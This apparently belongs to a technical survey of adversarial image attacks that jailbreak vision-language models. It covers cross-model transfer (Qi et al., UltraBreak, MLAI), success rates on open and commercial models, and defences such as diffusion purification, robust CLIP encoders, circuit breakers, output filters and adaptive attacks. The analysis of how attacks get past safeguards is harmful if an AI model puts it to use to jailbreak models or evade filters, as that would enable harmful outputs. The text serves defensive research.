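Qi and colleagues reported transfer in 2023. They optimised images on each of three VLMs and tested them on the other two, using the same 1,225 text openings and Perspective toxicity scoring as in their main experiment. The figures are percentages of continuations with at least one toxic attribute. The attack is white-box when the surrogate and target are the same model.

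| Surrogate | Target: MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | Target: InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | Target: LLaVA (Llama 2 Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

All six transfers raised toxicity, with the largest effect between the two Vicuna models. The image optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxicity rate by 23.3 points, 86% of the increase from InstructBLIP's own image. Transfer to the Llama 2 model was much weaker, at 20% to 26% of the white-box gain. The two Vicuna models are similar because they use the same type of image encoder and leave Vicuna's weights unchanged, so the pattern is roughly what the later work on similar models would predict.

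The figures slightly overstate the attack's success because Qi and colleagues report the best of four perturbation settings for each pair, and the highest of four noisy measurements tends to be too high. The repeated runs varied by only a few points, so this selection could account for part of the smallest gains but not for the larger ones.

A rise in toxicity is weaker evidence of transfer than a jailbreak. The text openings in this test invite toxic continuations and contain no request that the model could refuse, so an image can raise the score by making the model's language coarser. Images optimised on 66 insulting sentences seem likely to do that. In the same paper, the adversarial text made MiniGPT-4 produce more toxic continuations but comply less with requests about violence and crime. A transferred image might likewise make another model more offensive without making it more willing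 to help with a crime.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to elicit compliant answers and tested whether other models then gave useful harmful answers, whereas Qi and colleagues optimised images to elicit insults and counted offensive text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe Qi and colleagues' 2023 result as increased toxicity in other models, but not full jailbreak transfer.

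Results in the wider literature are just as hard to combine. In a list of earlier papers that they say is incomplete, Schaeffer and colleagues mark four as reporting transfer, four as reporting failure and two as mixed. Two of the four papers reporting transfer tried to make models produce a chosen output or misclassify an image, and a third combined misclassification with jailbreaks. The fourth, by Niu and colleagues, is the jailbreak paper that did not report rates without an attack.

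### A 2026 result that does conflict

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report UltraBreak, an attack that optimises a single image on a single surrogate model. They used Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the surrogate and tested the image on five other open VLMs. The requests came from AdvBench, SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench, a collection of 1,680 harmful requests for multimodal models. They scored the responses with a version of the HarmBench classifier.

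On AdvBench, the average success rate on the five models rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2%. Some of this had nothing to do with the image, because the attack also adds fixed wording to each request. For four of the five models, Cui and colleagues measured what the request and its added wording achieved with no image:

| Model | No attack (%) | Added wording, no image (%) | Added wording and image (%) |
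|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

LLaVA-1.6 complied almost as often with the wording alone as with the image, so its compliance rate of nearly 93% counts toward the headline average but provides almost no evidence of transfer. On the other three models, the image raised compliance by 28 to 62 percentage points. In the earlier study, only close relatives of the attacked models had shown gains that large.

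On SafeBench, GLM-4.1V complied with 46.0% of unmodified requests, 7.6% of those using the attack's wording without an image, and 66.0% of those using the full attack. The full attack therefore raised compliance by 20 points over the unmodified requests and 58 points over the wording alone. The 20-point increase is the fairer measure of what an attacker gains over simply asking.

The judge may be unreliable, since Schaeffer and colleagues had dropped a HarmBench classifier that disagreed too often with their own reading, but judge error is unlikely to explain the AdvBench result. The same classifier labeled almost no answers from the three Qwen models as harmful without an attack, so it was not just counting refusals as harmful. Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench answers with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and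 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL, but only to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. At least some of the transferred answers were therefore substantive, though most of those from GLM-4.1V were probably poor.

These results are compatible with the earlier study's finding, which concerned the usual objective, but conflict with the broader reading that image jailbreaks do not transfer between VLMs. Cui and colleagues reproduced the finding with UMK, a 2024 attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together. UMK succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate but on an average of only 5.2% on other models, slightly below the rate with no attack. The transfer came from a different method, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had left open.

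UltraBreak also bears on the two explanations. Qwen2-VL and GLM-4.1V come from separate families and did not start training from a common projector, so an image that works on both can't depend entirely on how one projector translates visual features. How closely a model is related to the surrogate doesn't neatly predict its vulnerability either. Qwen2.5-VL, the surrogate's direct successor, was only half as vulnerable on AdvBench as the older Qwen-VL-Chat.

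Cui and colleagues also repeated Qi's attack. The image did not transfer, but it also failed on its own surrogate, Qwen2-VL, so the result doesn't test transfer. Qwen2-VL complied with 0.95% of SafeBench requests when given the image and 18.41% with no attack. Newer refusal training may resist an image optimised only on insults, or the reproduction may have been weak. Either way, the 2023 success rates on MiniGPT-4 can't be assumed to hold for later models.

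### Commercial models

Hao and colleagues tested their 2024 attack, MLAI, on three commercial models, Gemini, ChatGLM and Qwen. They optimised the images on MiniGPT-4 and used 60 requests about illegal activity, malware and physical harm. Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human judgements of harm, labelled between 39.84% and 60.11% of attempts successful, depending on the model and topic. The average rate across the nine combinations of model and topic was only 16.43 percentage points below the rate on MiniGPT-4.

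The experiment can't show that the optimised pixels caused these results, because Hao and colleagues give no rates for the commercial models without an attack. If the pixels were responsible, the transfer would be remarkably good for an attack that uses the ordinary loss. The baselines may have been low, since plain-text requests on the same topics succeeded less than 4% of the time on MiniGPT-4, but commercial models may behave differently.

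The pictures themselves are a second possible cause, because MLAI starts from an image that matches the topic of the request. In a separate test on the open models, Hao and colleagues found that even a blank image raised the success rate substantially and a matching picture raised it further. The commercial test needed a control with the same pictures before optimisation. MLAI also uses several images for each request, which gives the attacker more chances. The study must have scored more than one answer per request, because 60 single answers cannot produce a rate such as 49.59%, but it does not report how many it scored.

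Cui and colleagues did measure baselines on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The average success rate was 20.00% with no attack and 32.26% with UltraBreak, and the gain on each model was between 10 and 14 points. Judging by the published percentages, each model received about 50 requests. With so few, the gain on any one model could be due to chance, but a rough 95% interval for the average gain runs from 2 to 22 points. UltraBreak probably had a real effect, but its size is very uncertain.

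It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the image. The requests here also included the added wording, and Cui and colleagues report no test of that wording alone on commercial models. They also left out the most harmful requests, partly for ethical reasons and partly to avoid losing access to the services. The rates therefore apply to milder requests, which models tend to answer more readily, and are little evidence of how the attack would perform on the requests that developers guard against most closely.

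The gain disappeared on larger models. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025 and the most recent closed models in any of these studies. GPT-5's rate was 24% without an attack and 26% with UltraBreak, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. If each test again used about 50 requests, the true gain could be as high as about 19 points on GPT-5 and 7 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, still well below the gains on Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL. The baselines are high for models with extensive refusal training, probably because many of the requests were mild or the judge was generous.

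Cui and colleagues attribute their attack's failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the size of those models. Within one family of open models, the attack worked less well on larger targets, and they describe the two closed models as at least ten times larger than the surrogate. The developers have not published either model's size, so this gap is a reasonable assumption. Stronger refusal training, different image preprocessing or filters around the model could also cause the failure, and nobody outside the companies can separate these causes by sending images and reading answers. Cui and colleagues expect a larger surrogate to do better against large models, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

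## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

Ye and colleagues group defences for vision-language models by when they act. While the model runs, a defence can clean the input, adjust the internal computation or check the output. During training, developers can fine-tune the model on adversarial examples. In published tests, some researchers optimised their images against the defended model, while others reused images optimised against the undefended one, which is a much easier test for a defence to pass.

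### Cleaning the input

An adversarial image works through precise pixel values, so a defender can try to disturb them before the model receives the picture. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which relies on a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in stages. DiffPure first mixes random noise $\eta$ into the uploaded image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

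The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the attacker's pattern with it. Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, and gave the noise a weight $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which leaves the image a weight of 0.97, 0.87 or 0.66. At the highest noise level, the diffusion model has to redraw much of the picture.

They purified the images they had optimised on MiniGPT-4 and repeated the test with 1,225 toxic text openings. Perspective flagged 34.8% of continuations with an ordinary image and these percentages with adversarial ones:

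| Adversarial image | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

Purification brought the images with no pixel limit back to the ordinary rate at every noise level. The 16/255 images, which the attack had altered least, were the hardest to clean. Only the middle noise level worked well on them, and the other two removed less than a third of the increase caused by the attack. Qi and colleagues call all three levels effective, which overstates the results for the small pixel limits. The rates don't rise or fall consistently as the noise grows, so randomness in the purification may have contributed.

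This test can't measure how much image content purification destroys, because the text openings require no information from the picture. A purified image that had lost all its content would score just as well. A diffusion model that redraws fine detail could plausibly garble small print in a document or a number on a sign. The test measured offensive language, and Qi and colleagues did not repeat their 40 harmful requests with purified images.

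A developer can also reject suspicious inputs instead of cleaning them. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a sequence of tokens. Chameleon turns images into tokens too, so Rando and colleagues applied the same measure to their jailbreak images. GCG's odd strings raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51, but the images lowered it by more than 1 compared with ordinary pictures, so a filter that looks for high perplexity would let the jailbreak images through.

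### Training the encoder against PGD

Adversarial training implements the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. PGD finds a damaging image within the perturbation budget, and training adjusts the weights to withstand it. Qi and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding at the scale of modern language models. They also point out that most such defences assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model can answer with any text.

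Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided both problems by training only the image encoder. Their method, FARE, needs no labels:

$$\phi_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i) \big\|_2^2$$

For each training image $x_i$, ten steps of PGD search for the altered version $z$ whose features under the new encoder are furthest from the original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$'s features for the unaltered image. Training then moves the new encoder's features for $z$ back towards those original features. The unaltered image is also within the perturbation budget, so a small loss means that the new encoder gives ordinary images nearly the same features as the original did. A developer can therefore swap it into a VLM without retraining the projector or the language model. The researchers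 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP itself.

The robust encoder did best against a third party who plants an image. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures for each and 10,000 iterations of a refined PGD. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, even with a perturbation budget of 2/255. None succeeded against the encoder trained at 4/255, with a budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. Attacks at 4/255 that aimed only to make answers wrong still cut LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks from 65.0 to 26.3 with the robust encoder, and from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original.

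To test jailbreaks, the group ran Qi and colleagues' attack separately against each version of LLaVA and counted how many of the 40 requests succeeded. TeCoA is an earlier form of adversarial training for CLIP that uses ImageNet's labels.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

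With FARE, an attack at eight times the training budget added only three successes. An attack at 64/255 added ten, compared with 24 for the original encoder. At that budget, nine of the 11 requests that Schlarmann and colleagues class as identity attacks succeeded with FARE, up from three without an attack, but only two of the 13 crime requests did, compared with nine for the original encoder. A robust encoder also can't stop the 12 to 14 requests that succeed without any attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness.

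Both defences made LLaVA perform worse when it wasn't under attack. FARE lowered its average score on the four benchmarks from 76.2 to 65.0, and TeCoA lowered it to 55.2. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6% under FARE. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was present in a picture. The encoder trained at 2/255 reduced the average less, to 71.1, but the jailbreak test didn't include it.

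### Interrupting harmful answers inside the language model

A robust encoder has to neutralise every harmful image. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever input had led to it. Their method retrains a model on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful responses, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for some models, refusals. Each set has its own loss:

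$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, \mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\| \mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \big\|_2$$

The vector $\mathrm{rep}$ holds the activations inside the original or retrained model. On a harmful text $x_s$, training turns the retrained model's vector until it is perpendicular to the original's. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so training has no incentive to turn the vector further. On a harmless text $x_r$, training keeps the two vectors close. When the retrained model starts to write something harmful, its activations should then become unusable to the rest of the network, and its answer should break down.

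This retraining addresses the weakness of refusals that act mainly on the first few tokens. When Zou and colleagues wrote the start of a harmful answer and let a text model continue, Mistral complied 95.0% of the time before the retraining and 4.9% after. For Llama 3, the rates were 84.9% and 3.3%.

Circuit breakers were also tested on LLaVA-NeXT, which was retrained with images added to the training data and then attacked with white-box PGD at 32/255 for 1,000 steps. People judged the answers to 133 harmful requests that involved pictures, and found that the retrained model complied 84% less often than the original. Its scores on two benchmarks of ordinary multimodal use stayed within 0.5% of the original's. Instructing the original model to avoid harmful answers did not protect it, since the retrained model complied 85% less often than the instructed one.

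To test whether circuit breakers need images in training, Rando and colleagues trained them on Chameleon using text alone, then optimised new attacks against the protected model. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for one kind of jailbreak image and from 70.0% to 3.8% for the other. Images optimised on several requests and tried on unseen ones succeeded at most 10.0% of the time. These attacks had no limit on pixel changes, so they are a harder test than PGD at 32/255. The result fits the idea behind circuit breakers, which is that a harmful answer should produce similar internal representations whether text or an image provoked it.

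Against the first kind of image, the protected Chameleon refused 66.2% of requests and gave a harmful answer to none, so about a third of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Rando and colleagues report that the protected model often produced gibberish, which the judges sometimes mistook for a jailbreak, so they excluded answers with more than 15 special characters. Gibberish is an acceptable response to a harmful request but would be a serious problem in response to a harmless one. A multimodal benchmark would catch this problem only if its questions resembled those that trigger the mechanism. In Zou and colleagues' text models, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

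Circuit breakers do not stop attacks whose output is harmless in itself. Zou and colleagues say the method would not stop an image from changing a classifier's label, and the same should apply to an image that makes a model write a false caption.

### Restoring activations in speech models

Djanibekov and colleagues defended speech models without retraining them. They started from the hypothesis that adversarial noise works through a small share of neurons that react strongly to it. To find these neurons, they compared each neuron's activation $a$ on the attacked and the clean recording at every position $t$ in the sequence, and averaged the differences:

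$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\, \big| a_{\text{attacked}}(t) - a_{\text{clean}}(t) \big|$$

Activation patching replaced the activations of the neurons with the largest changes, between 0.1% and 20% of neurons depending on the experiment, with those that a clean recording produces. A deployed system has only the recording it receives, so it would first use a denoising program to estimate the clean version.

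On Qwen2-Audio, 20.5% of the attack recordings failed without a defence, and up to 99% failed with patching. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model left answers to ordinary audio questions as good as before, rated 6.80 out of 10 compared with 6.77. It raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.64% to 3.15%, while adding a constant to the audio encoder's most sensitive neurons raised it to 85.93%.

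The safety and usefulness results come from two different versions of the defence. In the safety test, Djanibekov and colleagues patched in activations from the actual clean recordings, so that denoising errors would not affect the result. In the usefulness test, they used denoised audio, as a real system would. The safety figure is therefore probably optimistic. Their judge also counted meaningless answers as safe. Patching triples the computation needed for each answer.

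The denoising program alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, and patching did not improve on that. Patching kept the answers more useful, whereas denoising alone lowered their rating to 6.28. But a simple noise filter defeated almost every attack recording, so the recordings must be fragile, and testing against them can't establish which defence would resist a more robust attack.

### Checking the answer

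An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. It works the same way whether the attacker used pixels, sound or text, and it doesn't assume a perturbation budget. A provider can add or update the filter without changing the model.

Such a filter depends on the accuracy of its classifier. Qi and colleagues warn that moderation tools have limited accuracy, disagree with one another and can wrongly block harmless text. False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful answers but also blocks 1% of harmless ones would block about eleven harmless answers for every harmful one.

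Zou and colleagues tested a related safeguard in which a small classifier checks the activations of each token the model generates. If it flags one, the system stops and substitutes a refusal. They set the threshold so that harmless conversations triggered refusals about as often as they did with circuit breakers. Across five settings, from plain requests to strong white-box attacks, the better classifier cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 14.3% on Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% on Llama 3. Circuit breakers cut it to 11.2% and 3.1%. All these attacks used text or text embeddings, and none were optimised against the classifier. Zou and colleagues say attackers can generally defeat such classifiers easily.

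Filters and purification protect a model only when the provider runs it. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker with a private copy can run the model without these defences.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

PGD finds a harmful input only if the gradient leads towards it. A defence can therefore defeat PGD either by removing the harmful inputs or by making the gradient useless while those inputs remain. Researchers call a gradient made useless in this way masked or obfuscated. This can happen when a processing step is discontinuous, or when a random step gives a different gradient every time.

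Suppose a defender takes the earlier logistic example, with weights $(4, -6, 2)$ and offset $-4.96$, and rounds each input to the nearest half before the model receives it. The starting input $(0.50, 0.20, 0.98)$ becomes $(0.5, 0, 1)$, which gives a target probability of 0.28. A tiny change to any input leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But the input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives a probability of 0.74, and an attacker with no limit on how far the inputs can change could find it by trying a few values. PGD's failure here therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. Chameleon's image tokens also blocked the gradient until Rando and colleagues found a way round it.

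In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) fine-tuned CLIP to give clean and perturbed images similar features, and wrote that this helps by "effectively obfuscating gradients". They may have used the phrase loosely, since such training can also make an encoder less sensitive to perturbations. If they meant it literally, though, low success rates for gradient attacks would be weak evidence that their encoder is robust.

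An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. If $D$ is a purifier, an ordinary attacker minimises $\ell(x; q, y)$ without accounting for $D$, while an adaptive attacker tries to minimise $\ell(D(x); q, y)$. Qi and colleagues optimised their images with the ordinary objective and acknowledge that DiffPure might fail against an adaptive attack. The recordings in the speech study and the attacks on Zou and colleagues' activation classifier were not adaptive either.

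The tests of robust encoders and of Chameleon's circuit breakers were stronger because the researchers optimised against the defended models. With FARE, success also rose steadily as the budget grew, as one would expect if the gradient still worked. But these attacks were only partly adaptive because they kept their usual objectives, which reward an answer that opens by agreeing. A model with circuit breakers might open that way and then become incoherent, so a low loss would be weak evidence that the attack had worked.

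Defences against text attacks have performed poorly in adaptive tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two evaluations. In one, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight published defences tested, and in the other, more than 90% of the time against twelve. The larger evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), includes two defences that let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same pattern in text-based defences and notes that adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents remain limited. These results mostly concern text, but there is little reason to expect image defences to do better, because an image attacker has more values to adjust and an easier optimisation problem.

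*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that a stronger attack on the input embeddings succeeded every time against both of the text models that Zou and colleagues protected with circuit breakers. An image can produce only some of the embeddings available to such an attack, so this result doesn't prove that an image would break the protected LLaVA-NeXT or Chameleon. But the low attack success rates reported for those two models could reflect weak attacks. The same paper advises caution about any claim of high robustness to unconstrained continuous attacks, which include image attacks with no limit on pixel changes.

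### Why a guarantee for small changes does not cover every image

Some defences for classifiers come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate. It states that no change within a budget $\varepsilon$ of a given image can alter the answer:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Adversarial training aims for this property but doesn't prove it. Even a valid certificate protects only the neighbourhood of the original image $x$, and a malicious user has no reason to stay there. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value can take at most nine of its 256 levels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the neighbourhood is therefore at most this fraction of all possible images:

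$$\left(\frac{9}{256}\right)^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{-218{,}867}$$

Certifying every photograph ever taken would barely change the fraction of possible images that are certified. Qi and colleagues similarly object to defences that assume small perturbations, because a jailbreak image doesn't have to resemble a recognisable picture.

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget can still help against larger perturbations, as FARE did at 32/255, but this was an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and the protection had weakened considerably by 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues did not test jailbreak images with unlimited perturbations. The guarantee is more useful against a third party whose planted image has to pass as an ordinary photograph, because that attacker can make only small changes.
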